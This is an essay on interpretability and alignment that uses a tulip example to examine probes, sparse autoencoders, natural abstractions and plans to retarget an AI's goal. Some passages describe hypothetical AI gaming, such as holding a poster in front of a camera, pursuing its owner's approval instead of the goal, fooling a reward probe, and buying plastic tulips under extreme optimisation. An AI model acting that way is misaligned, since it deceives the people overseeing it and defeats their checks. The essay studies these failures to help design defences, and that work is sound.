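A high AUC shows only that something in the activations correlates with the labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe trained on texts by people and by ChatGPT. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, and the probe turned out to respond most strongly to punctuation. Similarly, if all the tulips in the engineer's photographs are red, a probe for red, cup-shaped flowers will get a perfect score. If all her tulip sentences contain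 the word "tulip", a probe for that word will also get a perfect score.

Even a probe that correctly tracks tulips does not show that the model uses the concept, because the activations may contain information about tulips that doesn't affect what the model does next.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

For a sparse autoencoder, the engineer collects activations from a large body of ordinary text, often hundreds of millions of words and word fragments. She then trains a small network to take each list of activations apart and put it back together. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the usual form:

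f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line turns the activations x into a much longer list f, with one number for each feature. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero and allows none below zero. The second line rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its number. Training reduces

|x − x̂|² + λ S(f)

where the first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations, and S(f) is larger when more features are active or when they are more strongly active. The constant λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity.

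The result is thousands of unnamed features. To name one, researchers look at the texts that activate it most and write down what these have in common, or ask a language model to do so. The names can be badly wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

A name can also be too broad. Another of their features was described as "mentions of living rooms", and it detected the phrase with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences but 0.64 in sentences translated into French. Kantamneni and colleagues then translated "living room" into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English phrase and not active at all on the French one. A feature labelled "tulip" might likewise respond to the English word and miss a French sentence about *tulipes*.

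Without further assumptions, autoencoder training also cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out. If a model has seen only red tulips, an autoencoder trained on it has no basis for separating "tulip" from "red cup shape".

Training an autoencoder to keep few features active can also make it merge concepts that the model represents separately. Leask and colleagues describe a model that represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder could use six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active for each coloured shape. With nine features, it could use one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time. A large autoencoder might therefore have features for "red tulip" and "yellow tulip" but none for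 "tulip".

### Whether two runs find the same features

If a model had one true list of features and autoencoders found it, two autoencoders trained on the same model should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting numbers. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, choosing the matches that were most similar overall. They did this once using the directions that detect the features and once using the directions that rebuild the activations. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and each of its directions was within about 45 degrees of its partner's.

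By this standard, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features when trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% when trained on the larger Llama 3 8B. With nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. Agreement was higher with longer training and with an older autoencoder design, and lower when the autoencoders had more features.

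Many of the unmatched features still had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. So if a single autoencoder has no tulip feature, that is weak evidence that the model has no concept of a tulip, because another run might find the feature.

Autoencoders find more of the same features when they are trained on more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. For one autoencoder design on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Yet even with 5 million tokens, the autoencoder rebuilt the model's activations almost as well as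 the reference. An engineer could therefore have an autoencoder that rebuilds activations well but has almost none of the features that one trained on more data would find.

The differences between runs may be less serious than they look from the percentages. Ghosh and colleagues describe later work in which the unstable features carried little information and lay in small regions of the activation space that recurred from run to run. Autoencoders from different runs would then recover the same region but divide it into different features. A person could still locate information about flowers in such a region, but could not treat any one direction in it as the model's concept of a tulip.

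### Whether the features are basic units

Researchers would like a complete list of features, none of which breaks down into simpler ones. Leask and colleagues tested completeness by moving features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. If an added feature improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction, it contained information the smaller one had missed. They compared autoencoders with 1,536 and 768 features, both trained on the small language model GPT-2, and classed 657 of the larger one's features as new. The rest resembled features the smaller one already had.

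To test whether features break down into simpler ones, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's features. It expressed each of the 49,152 directions as a combination of about four from a list of 2,304 simpler ones. The feature for Albert Einstein split into scientists, famous people, Germany and, less helpfully, words that start with a capital E. A tulip feature might similarly split into "flower", "spring", "the Netherlands" and "words that start with T".

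These simpler directions explained 55% of the variation. A language model given only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The features clearly have parts, but those parts don't fully account for them. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose the size of the list to suit the task.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a more hopeful account of these findings. They suppose that a model builds each representation by adding up a few directions, which they call atoms, from a very large fixed stock. They prove that if the texts are varied enough to include every combination of atoms, the stock is unique in the sense that any smaller stock that described the texts equally well would need at least twice as many directions for at least one text.

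They explain the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree" to save effort. To describe a tree alone, the person then needs a second invented word, "nosidewalk". This leaves the person with as many words as before and longer descriptions, so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are better.

It follows that a small autoencoder should find the most common atoms, and a larger one should find those and some rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had a match at all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. The theory also predicts that a broad feature such as "flower", which splits into narrower ones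 as the autoencoder grows, should return once the autoencoder is large enough. In three concept hierarchies, including one of species, both broad and narrow concepts were easiest to find at the two largest sizes.

This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's result, because common atoms may recur reliably while the rest of a long list varies. Paulo and Belrose found that the features shared by all nine autoencoders tended to be among the most frequently active. "Tulip" is a fairly rare concept, so it may be in the part that varies. The proof also depends on seeing every combination of atoms, and a collection with only red tulips lacks some of them.

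### Autoencoders against simple probes

Since no one has a list of the concepts a model really uses, Kantamneni and colleagues judged autoencoders by whether they help with a practical job. They took 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they selected the autoencoder features whose average activity differed most between the yes and no examples, and trained a probe on those features alone. They compared these probes with ordinary probes trained on the model's activations.

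The autoencoder probes beat the ordinary ones on 2.2% of the tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected them to help when examples were few, when one answer was rare or when some labels were wrong, but on average they didn't. They also tended to do worse when the test examples differed from the training examples. Autoencoder probes that used the whole text instead of its last token did better 19.6% of the time, but this fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could use the whole text too.

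A single feature did beat the ordinary probe in one case. In a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, Kantamneni and colleagues estimated that a quarter of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, a feature that responded to ungrammatical text was right more often than a probe trained on the faulty labels. A probe learns the mistakes in its labels, while an autoencoder is trained without labels. This could be an advantage if someone has labelled paintings and plastic flowers as tulips.

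Kantamneni and colleagues describe their study as one data point, and the models they used date from 2024. Still, a simple probe looks like the better tool for an engineer who knows she is looking for the concept of a tulip and can collect examples. Autoencoders remain useful for finding concepts she hasn't thought of.

### Changing the concept and watching the behaviour

Neither tool shows on its own that the model uses what it has found. To test that, the engineer can change the activations while the model is running. If w is the tulip direction, scaled to have length 1, she can remove it by replacing x with

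x′ = x − (x · w) w

or strengthen it by adding a multiple of w. If the model uses this direction to represent tulips, removing it should spoil its answers about when tulips flower and leave its answers about roses alone.

The standard tests for autoencoders include several such experiments. In one, researchers change a single attribute of a thing and check whether its other attributes stay the same. In another, they remove the features for one category and measure the effect on the others. Ghosh and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on more data did not consistently do better on these tests. The results varied most when the aim was to make a model forget a whole subject.

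Earlier attempts to use features in this way had mixed results, according to Kantamneni and colleagues. Features helped researchers find and remove bias in classifiers, but worked less well than simpler methods for removing knowledge about biological weapons from a model.

An intervention can also have the expected effect even if the direction doesn't represent tulips. If most tulips in the training data are red and cup-shaped, removing a "red cup shape" direction would damage the model's answers about tulips too. A failed intervention doesn't prove that the direction is irrelevant either, because the model may represent tulips in more than one place. The engineer learns most from unusual cases, such as yellow tulips, where "tulip" and "red cup shape" lead to different predictions.

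### What a theory would add

All these methods leave the engineer to guess what kind of thing she is looking for. In their post *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell compare current interpretability research to "throwing darts in the dark", because researchers can't say exactly what they are looking for or what they have found. They argue that a mathematical account of human concepts would tell researchers what to look for, and eventually let them calculate how closely a network's concept matches a human one.

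A theory of abstraction might also explain why a few examples could be enough to identify a concept, as they are for a baby learning the word "apple". Suppose the engineer knows that a feature is one of 16,000 natural concepts. If each yes-or-no example is chosen to halve the possibilities, about 14 examples are enough, because 2^14 is about 16,000. Jenner described this as the best account he could give of how a theory of abstraction would help interpretability. He added that looking at the examples that activate a part of the model would work only if that part is a natural abstraction.

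Researchers can already search a model for a concept using a mathematical description of it. Kaarel Hänni and his team, in a training programme under Wentworth, proposed listing the relations that a concept must satisfy and then searching for features that fit. His main example is a 2022 experiment on truth by Collin Burns and colleagues. If a statement is true, its negation is false, so they looked for a feature that took opposite values on each statement and its negation. They used no labels showing which statements were true, and the feature they found matched the truth fairly well.

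More than one thing may satisfy such relations. Hänni notes that if we searched for a model's preferences between gambles using the usual rules of consistent preference, the expected value of any quantity would fit equally well. Redundancy and mediation are also such relations, but the theorems on natural latents show that together they leave much less freedom in what can satisfy them.

### A test for a natural tulip

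The theory suggests a test an engineer could run on a network to check a direction she has found or to choose between several.

1. *Choose separate views of the same plants.* One view could be a photograph of the blossom and another a photograph of the leaves. She should take them on different days, because two parts of one photograph also share its light and its camera, which have nothing to do with species.
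2. *Choose a candidate variable.* A single yes-or-no feature for tulips will do if the garden contains only tulips and sunflowers. In a garden with roses too, blossoms still predict leaves among the plants that are not tulips. The candidate then has to be a whole group of features that says which species each plant belongs to.
3. *Measure redundancy.* She records the candidate's value when the network sees both views, then checks how well she can recover that value from each view alone.
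4. *Measure mediation.* Among plants with the same value of the candidate, she checks whether the network's activations for the blossom still help to predict its activations for the leaves. If they do, the candidate has missed something that connects the two.
5. *Check specificity.* She tries cases that separate the tulip from its near neighbours.
6. *Intervene.* She shows the network a sunflower's blossom, changes the candidate to its tulip value, and checks whether the network now predicts a tulip's leaves and flowering season. Predictions that do not depend on species should stay the same.

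A candidate that mediates between the views contains at least the human concept, provided that people can recognise a tulip from either view alone. A redundant candidate contains nothing beyond the human concept, provided that the human concept explains the whole connection between the views.

Both errors have to be small, since the guarantee disappears if blossom and leaves are each wrong 11% of the time. Mediation is harder to measure, because if her method finds no remaining link between blossom and leaves, the method may be too weak to detect one.

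A candidate can pass both measurements and still be the wrong concept. If every tulip in the garden is red and nothing else is, "tulip" and "red" take the same values throughout, so their scores are identical. For a model that handles both pictures and text, the fifth step might use these cases:

| Test case | A "living tulip" feature | A "red cup-shaped flower" feature | A feature for the word "tulip" |
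|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a yellow tulip | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Photograph of a red plastic tulip | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| French sentence about yellow *tulipes* | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| English address on Tulip Street | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

Researchers have often tried the last two steps, specificity checks and interventions, on real networks. The translations of "living room" are an example of a specificity check, and interventions are now routine. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell measured redundancy and mediation in a much smaller trial, using data on about 150 irises with four measurements each. To represent two minds, they ran a standard clustering program twice from different starting points. The program is far simpler than a neural network.

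The redundancy error is the information about a flower's group that is lost by ignoring one of the four measurements, and it ranged from 0.004 to 0.177 bits. From these errors, the theory implied that someone who knew a flower's group in one run would be uncertain about its group in the other by at most 0.37 or 0.44 bits, depending on which run's group they knew. The actual uncertainty was 0.22 bits, out of about 1.57 bits needed to identify the group, so the two runs had found nearly the same kinds of iris.

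The trial shows that people can do the calculation and that the bound can be low enough to be informative, but it tests the theory only lightly. Mediation held exactly, because the clustering program assumes that measurements are independent within each group, although in a real iris a long petal is probably also a wide one. The redundancy test was also less demanding than recovering the group from one measurement alone. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their bound leaves out any difference between the two runs' predictions about new flowers. No one seems to have published results from carrying out the whole procedure on a neural network.

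### Whether interpretability is missing something

Wentworth argues for this work by criticizing existing interpretability research. He holds that researchers can sometimes recover a rough program for what a network computes, but have no reliable way to tell what the quantities in that program represent. For example, they might find that a model multiplies two numbers and compares the result with a third, but not know that one of the numbers stands for tulips.

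Lang, Chan and Jenner replied in 2023 that interpretability researchers already work on this problem, and that the two tasks are closely linked. People usually understand a network's inputs, so if they can also follow how the network transforms those inputs, they can test guesses about what its internal quantities mean. For example, a unit that combines detectors for petals, stems and long leaves is more likely to represent a flower than one that combines detectors for wheels and windows. They cited earlier work on image classifiers in which researchers had used this method to confirm what units meant.

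Wentworth answered that we already know a network's full calculation and its inputs, so if knowing those were enough, there would be no interpretability problem. He accepted that the approach had worked for small pieces of networks, such as those that detect edges in pictures, but said that it fails as the calculations get larger. Jenner agreed about the past results but thought that he and Wentworth might disagree about how to extend them to realistic cases.

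The "living room" feature supports part of each position. Although it had an AUC of 0.99 and an accurate-looking name, it referred to something narrower than the name suggested, which is the gap Wentworth describes. However, the researchers discovered this with ordinary tools, by changing the input and watching the feature. Their check worked because they thought of trying other languages, and they had no guidance on which other checks they needed before they could trust the name. A theory would be most useful if it specified when the checks were sufficient. The present theory does so only in part, because it requires the engineer to test each view separately but leaves her to decide which views to include.

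### The shortage of experiments

Lang, Chan and Jenner also complained that the natural abstractions programme had run very few experiments. Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly a claim about the world, and he developed much of the mathematics to test it. During 2021 he said several times that he hoped to begin experiments soon, but by early 2023, nearly two years after he announced the project, there had been no major test. The critics thought ordinary interpretability research was making more progress on whether networks share concepts.

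Wentworth replied that he had run some simple checks the previous summer on networks that recognise handwritten digits. They tested an earlier version of the theory, based on information that survives at a distance, and not redundancy or mediation. He said that he runs experiments when they help him find the right answer, and wasn't trying to produce an impressive defence of the hypothesis. He had yet to work out some details of the theory, and without them it was hard to know whether an experiment was measuring the right thing.

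That is a fair reason to put off a decisive experiment, but it becomes less convincing with time. Hänni suggested many searches in his post, including one for energy and other conserved quantities in a network trained to predict physical systems. His team had run none of the new ones when he wrote it. The later iris trial didn't use a neural network. In their latest yearly plan, from 2025, Wentworth and Lorell still say that how networks represent patterns in their data is a wide-open question. One of the three critics later wrote that he stood by the criticisms in their review and that people now seemed to discuss natural abstractions much less.

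The narrow choice of examples adds to the difficulty. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for returning repeatedly to gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, and for often being vague about how the mathematics applies to them. It proposes trying each new piece of theory on a fixed list of concepts, including balls, oranges, dogs in general, one particular dog, monogamy and consciousness. A commenter suggested adding chairs, which vary so much in shape that their use may be all they have in common. Someone replied in the same discussion that people will eventually work out how to test whether nearly all minds pick up some of the same concepts.

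A modest test is possible with existing tools. Paulo and Belrose have nine autoencoders for the same model and know which features recur in all nine and which appear in only one. Someone could choose separate views for a sample of these features and measure each feature's redundancy and mediation errors. If natural concepts are the ones that different learners tend to find, features with low errors should recur across autoencoders more often than features that activate equally often but have high errors. A clear failure would suggest either that the theory describes the wrong property or that autoencoders are a poor way to find concepts that have it.

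## Stating an AI's goal in terms of tulips and checking it

An engineer who has found a model's concept of a tulip doesn't yet know what the model pursues, since it may use the concept only to predict what gardeners will buy. For the fifth premise to hold, she must be able to state a goal in terms of the concept and check that the AI pursues it.

### What "grow tulips" refers to

If an engineer defines the goal of growing tulips by a sensor reading, such as the number of tulips a camera detects, an AI could achieve that goal by holding a poster of a tulip field in front of the camera. The engineer could instead define tulips as arrangements of atoms, but nobody can write down which arrangements count, and people wanted tulips long before they knew about atoms.

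In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth traces the difficulty to people valuing latent variables. A person infers trees, cars and other people from what she sees. She doesn't value the light that reaches her eyes, and she doesn't directly value molecules either. The problem is to say what, if anything, in the world or in an AI's model corresponds to the latent variables in her model. Sometimes nothing does. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, and not just want to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, an AI that tries to help her can't do anything to make them happy.

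Wentworth models the person as an agent who chooses the action A with the highest value of

E[u(Λ) | A]

where Λ stands for the latent variables in her model, u(Λ) for how much she values each state they could be in, and E for an average weighted by her own beliefs. Her choices depend only on this average, so they reflect her estimates of how many tulips there are. She wants the AI to serve u(Λ) itself, which depends on the actual tulips. Her choices also reveal nothing about tulips that she cannot affect, such as those in a valley she will never visit, though she may care about them.

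Suppose an AI asks her to rank pictures of possible gardens. Plastic and living tulips look the same in most of the pictures, so she ranks them equally. In a few pictures she notices a factory label, and she ranks those low. The AI may conclude that she likes plastic tulips as long as the label is hidden. Wentworth's own example is an AI that learns that people prefer genocides that stay out of the news.

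Asking her to rank actions instead would not solve the problem, because she can't predict all their effects, and some actions may not fit into her model of the world. For example, someone who lived before modern science could not have judged a proposal to edit a tulip's genes. The AI will predict badly if it uses her model, but the things she values may not be defined in its own.

Natural abstractions can help with this problem for some goals. Wentworth points out that even an alien could learn about other trees by examining one. A concept like "tree" should therefore be defined in both the AI's model and the person's. That makes it possible to connect the AI's goal to what the person values, but someone still has to make the connection.

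### When the AI's model of the world changes

An older version of the problem arises when a single AI's own model changes. Designers define the AI's goal in terms of the basic parts of its original model (its ontology). The AI then learns a better model with different basic parts, and the goal no longer refers to anything in the new model. Peter de Blanc called this an *ontological crisis* in 2011.

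Yudkowsky's standard example is an AI told to make as much diamond as possible. Its designers define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others, and its model of physics treats atoms as basic objects. When the AI later learns nuclear physics, its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no basic object called a carbon atom. Unless something connects the old term to the new model, the AI might find no diamond anywhere, or settle on an arbitrary substitute.

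De Blanc suggested looking for a translation between the states of the old model and those of the new one that preserves, as nearly as possible, how the states change when the AI acts. The AI could then use this translation to restate its goal in terms of the new model. He worked this out for simple models with a finite number of states.

The theorems on natural latents help here if we treat the old model as Alice and the new one as Bob. Suppose "diamond" is a natural latent over a stone's hardness and the way it bends light, and both models make the same predictions about these two properties. Then whatever the new model uses to explain the connection between the properties determines which stones are diamonds, even if it describes the stones with quantum fields. Likewise, a new model that includes cells and DNA should still determine which plants are tulips.

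But models usually change because some of their predictions were wrong, and the theorems don't guarantee translation when the old and new predictions differ even slightly. New physics would barely change predictions about blossoms and leaves, so translation seems likely in practice, though nobody has proved it. The new model can also include distinctions that the old concept doesn't cover. For example, carbon atoms can have different numbers of neutrons, and a diamond made of carbon-14 would slowly decay into nitrogen. The old goal doesn't specify whether such a diamond counts.

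Even if a translation exists, someone has to rewrite the goal in the new terms. If the AI does this, the engineer has to check the result.

### Three separate checks

The statement "this AI's goal is to grow tulips" combines three claims, and an engineer needs different evidence for each.

| Claim | What the engineer needs | How the claim can be false |
|---|---|---|
| The goal refers to some concept | A part of the network that holds the goal and changes when the goal does | The AI runs on habits and has no such part |
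| That concept is the tulip | Cases that separate tulips from their near neighbours | The concept is "tulip-shaped object" or "what the owner takes for a tulip" |
| The system acts on the concept | Experiments that change the concept in the goal and nothing else | Another part of the network decides what the AI does |

A robot might fill a garden with tulips just by following habits such as watering dry soil and planting whatever is in the box. It would pass any test based on how many tulips come up, but if someone filled the box with onions, it would plant those instead.

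The tests for a natural tulip give the engineer evidence about which concept she has found, but she has to run them on the concept that the goal uses. A model might have separate concepts for living tulips and tulip-shaped objects, and use the first to answer questions about botany and the second to plan its gardening.

An AI may also represent growing tulips as its owner's goal while pursuing her approval instead. The two goals lead to the same actions as long as the owner can tell what is in the garden. To test whether the AI acts on the tulip concept, an engineer could change the represented goal from tulips to roses and see whether the AI orders rose bushes. That experiment alone could mislead the engineer, because an AI seeking approval would also order roses if it now believed the owner wanted them. The engineer should also test a case where the owner would approve of plastic flowers,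 to see whether the AI still grows real ones.

### How many examples it takes to pick out a concept

If a model already has the concept of a tulip, training only has to select it. Suppose the model has 2^20 (about a million) internal concepts, and each is equally likely to be the one the engineer means. Picking one takes 20 bits of information, or twenty yes-or-no examples that each halve the possibilities.

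Estimates like this give some reason to hope that ordinary training might be enough. Developers would reward the model for doing what people want, correct problems as they appear, and count on the model already having the right concept. In *The Plan* of 2023, Wentworth gave this roughly a 10% chance of working. He expects the model to have the right concept but expects the rewards to pick out a different one.

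Twenty examples are enough only if someone chooses them well. Photographs of tulips, buses and cats soon rule out nearly all of the million concepts, but more photographs of the same kind rule out few of the rest. "Picture of a tulip" and "what a labeller calls a tulip" could easily remain.

Every example in the training data is a picture, so an AI that learned "picture of a tulip" instead of "tulip" would still label all the ordinary examples correctly. It would mislabel a photograph of a tulip poster. If such photographs make up one in 10,000 of the data, twenty random examples have a 0.2% chance of including one, and a thousand have a chance of about 10%. An engineer who had thought of the problem could distinguish the two concepts by adding one such photograph. Photographs can't show some other differences, such as that a tulip hidden behind a wall is still a tulip. The engineer would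 need another kind of example to teach the AI that it counts.

"What a labeller calls a tulip" is harder to rule out, because it matches the labels even where they are wrong. Suppose the labeller always calls plastic tulips tulips. A learner that trusted every label would reject "living tulip" after one such mistake. If the learner instead assumed that 1% of labels are wrong at random, each of these mistaken labels would be 99 times as likely under the labeller's concept as under "living tulip". Four of them would shift the odds by a factor of 99^4, or about 96 million. The learner would then prefer the labeller's concept even if it had started out thinking that concept a million times less likely than "living tulip".

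Yudkowsky makes this argument about human feedback in general, in a passage that Wentworth quotes. People make systematic mistakes, so the concept that best predicts their ratings includes those mistakes. More examples from the same labeller only strengthen the case for the wrong concept. The engineer needs cases where someone has checked the answer another way, such as by digging up the plant.

### Retargeting the search

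Wentworth proposes writing the goal into the AI directly instead of using examples. He described the idea in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), and it is still part of *The Plan* (2025). For an AI that grows flowers, the procedure would work as follows.

1. *Find the concept.* The engineer locates the AI's internal concept of a living tulip.
2. *Find the search process.* She locates the part of the AI that takes a goal and looks for a way to achieve it.
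3. *Set the target.* She changes the input to the search process so that it refers to the concept of a living tulip.

Wentworth expects the details to be messier. The AI may have no single concept for the target, so the engineer would write a description using the concepts it does have. If it lacks "living tulip", she might combine "tulip-shaped", "alive" and "grows from a bulb". At 20 bits each, the three concepts would take 60 bits to specify. She would also have to set the target repeatedly during training, starting while the search process is still forming, so that the AI doesn't become capable while it has the wrong goal.

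If the procedure worked, it would remove one of the main worries about trained AI, which is that training rewards one goal and produces another. People would still have to choose a goal they would be happy for the AI to pursue.

The first step needs natural abstractions, or something like them. The other two need a search process that is separate enough to find, a place in it that holds the target, and no important planning outside it. Wentworth expects this mainly because people can take on almost any task. He gives the example of a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The colleague must have used the same general problem-solving ability for all of his tasks. An AI might also call its search process repeatedly for smaller problems, such as where to buy bulbs. The engineer would change only the outermost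 target and leave the AI to work out the smaller ones.

Readers disputed this picture in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. One argued that an AI that can do only 10^15 calculations cannot consider 10^100 plans. It might consider ten plans, or a million, and its success would depend mostly on which plans it came up with. If training on roses has shaped how the AI comes up with plans, giving it a new target won't change that, and it may never think of a good way to grow tulips.

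Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, for example, one can estimate the distance to any square by ignoring the walls, and this helps whichever square is the target. A general search process could produce such shortcuts itself by dropping some of a problem's constraints.

Another commenter cited Stockfish, a strong chess program that combines search with a lot of specialised knowledge about winning. Its target could easily be changed to keeping as many pawns as possible, but most of that knowledge would become useless, including its whole table of solved endgames. The commenter therefore expected retargeted AIs to lose to specialised ones. A third commenter accepted that retargeted AIs would be less efficient but thought they might be good enough.

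The maze and Stockfish examples suggest that whether an AI develops a general search process with a changeable target depends on how varied its training was. An AI trained to pursue many goals would benefit from such a process, while one trained only to play chess would not. But neither example shows that the target would be stored in one place. One part of a network could search for ways to grow tulips while another searches for ways to please its overseers, and changing the first part's target would not change the second's.

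Wentworth accepts that either of his assumptions, natural abstractions or a retargetable search, could fail. He argues that such a failure would also damage many rival plans that rely on interpretability, and that an AI without a general search process might not be very dangerous. One commenter thought it important that some of the rival plans can use weak interpretability tools, which might show only that an AI is thinking about pathogens, while retargeting needs tools good enough to find both the concept and the search process.

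*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) considers what to do after the target is in place. It groups retargeting with other plans that put a desire into an AI directly and then update it little or not at all. Limiting the updates helps because further training on flawed rewards could bring back the goal of "what a labeller calls a tulip". But the AI will keep learning about the world, and the concepts its goal depends on may change even if nobody updates the goal, as in the case of the diamonds.

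### What experiments have found

Researchers have mostly looked for retargetable goals in small networks trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a network learns to act in ways that earn more reward. In 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues studied a network that had learned to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner, and afterwards the network sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. The researchers found eleven groups of activations that tracked where the cheese was, and they could partly steer the network to other squares by changing those activations.

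This is some evidence for a changeable target, but the network had more than one goal and stored the position of the cheese in several places. The target was also just a position in a picture, much simpler than a concept such as "living tulip". *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent*, a 2024 post on a similar project, points out that finding where an agent stores its goal is separate from knowing which goal to give it and how the agent would encode that goal.

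*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) reports a less encouraging result from an attempt to find and change the goal of a small agent in an open-ended game. If the agent stored a goal, a probe should have been able to read it from the activations. But probes that used the activations did no better than a baseline that used only what the agent could observe, so the agent apparently had no explicit goal to change.

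The researcher could still change the agent's behaviour. He trained copies of it on other objectives, then moved some of their adjustable numbers into the original. Moving 500 to 50,000 of the agent's 5 million numbers (0.01% to 1%) was enough to make the original do as well on a new objective as the copy trained on it. In its summary, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes what he found as partly retargetable reflexes and says he failed to locate any goal-directed reasoning. The method requires a copy that already pursues the new objective, so an engineer could not use it to give the goal "living tulip" to an AI that had never pursued tulips. Larger agents with more varied training may well be different.

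Researchers have better evidence that some networks plan. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They used probes to read from the network's activations which way it planned to push the boxes, and by changing those activations they could often make it follow a different plan. Because they changed the plan but not the goal, the experiment is stronger evidence that the network has a search process than that it stores the target of that search in a particular place.

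In 2025, Anthropic reported something closer to a changeable target in its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote rhyming verse, its activations contained candidates for the last word of a line before it began the line. When researchers replaced one candidate with another word, the model wrote a line that led up to the new word. The last word of a line is a much narrower target than a goal that governs everything an AI does, but the rest of the model did adapt to the change, as retargeting requires.

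Other researchers use internal concepts to decide what to reward during training. *Features as Rewards* (2026) aims to make a language model retract or correct its own false statements. One probe reads the model's activations and flags claims that look false. When the model responds to a flagged claim, a second probe scores retractions and a third scores corrections, because the two need to be judged differently. Probes take little compute to run, so they can score many more attempts than people could. Someone could in principle use a probe for living tulips to reward an AI's gardening plans in the same way.

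The model might learn to fool the probe. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, acknowledges that simple versions of the method have this problem. Goodfire claims to have avoided it in its work on false statements by running the reward probe on a copy of the model that training does not change. It says that the method kept working through billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect false statements in the trained model.

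With the frozen copy, the model can no longer raise its score by rearranging its own activations, because the probe doesn't read them when assigning the reward. The model can only change what it writes, but it might still find text that the frozen copy misreads, and a stronger model would presumably be better at this. These are also a company's claims about its own method, and they are about false statements rather than goals. Even if the reward is based on the concept of a tulip, the trained AI's own goal might not refer to that concept, so all three checks would still be necessary.

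The essay also considers a model that learns mathematics from text written in pirate slang, when engineers want it to learn only the mathematics. They might remove the pirate direction from each training update, but according to Goodfire this doesn't work, because the model learns another way to represent the slang. Retargeting could fail similarly if an engineer edits the concept in one place and training rebuilds it in another.

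Finally, an engineer who trains an AI with a probe can't use the same probe as an independent test of the result. Goodfire suggests using one set of interpretability techniques for training and another for testing. That would help, unless both sets make the same errors. If the engineer developed both with photographs of red tulips, both might classify red cups as tulips.

### When a powerful AI looks for extreme cases

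A concept can pass every test on ordinary flowers and still be unsafe to use as a goal, because an AI with a goal decides what to produce, while a classifier only labels the flowers it is given. If anything scores well on the AI's concept of a tulip and is easier to produce than a real one, the AI has a reason to find it.

Suppose an AI has €100,000 to spend on as many tulips as possible. A living tulip costs 50 cents and a plastic one costs 5 cents, so it can buy 200,000 living tulips or 2 million plastic ones. If its concept of a tulip includes both, it will buy the plastic ones, and its owner will get nothing she wanted. This can happen even if the concept correctly classifies 99.99% of the flowers in ordinary gardens. If an engineer notices the plastic tulips and excludes them, the AI will move on to the next cheapest thing that fits its concept, which might be living petals grown in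 a dish without a plant.

This problem gets worse as the AI searches more designs. Suppose one in a million possible designs matches the tulip concept without being a tulip. An engineer who tests 10,000 random designs has only about a 1% chance of seeing one. An AI that searches a billion designs will find about a thousand, and it will choose one of them if it scores higher than a real tulip.

The theorems on natural latents don't rule this out. Redundancy and mediation are properties of a probability distribution, and the engineer measures them in a world where tulip blossoms grow on tulip plants. An AI that manufactures blossoms changes that distribution. Blossoms used to be good evidence of tulips because nothing else made blossoms like them.

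The model's concept may also be vague in the cases that matter. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) argues that even if an AI has concepts for the things people care about, those concepts could be very fuzzy, because training makes a concept only as precise as the task requires. For example, a model can learn to tell tulips from roses without learning whether petals in a dish count as a tulip.

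Wentworth takes the problem seriously. He warned in 2022 that retargeting did not seem reliable enough to try on a superintelligence, because a target that was slightly wrong could be disastrous. He would like a target that does limited harm if it is slightly off. But he also argues in *The Plan* that approximation is not what causes the trouble. Let U(x) be the true value of an outcome x and V(x) the value the AI assigns to it, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. If the AI picks the outcome v that is best by its own measure, and u is the outcome that is truly best, then

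U(v) ≥ V(v) − ε ≥ V(u) − ε ≥ U(u) − 2ε

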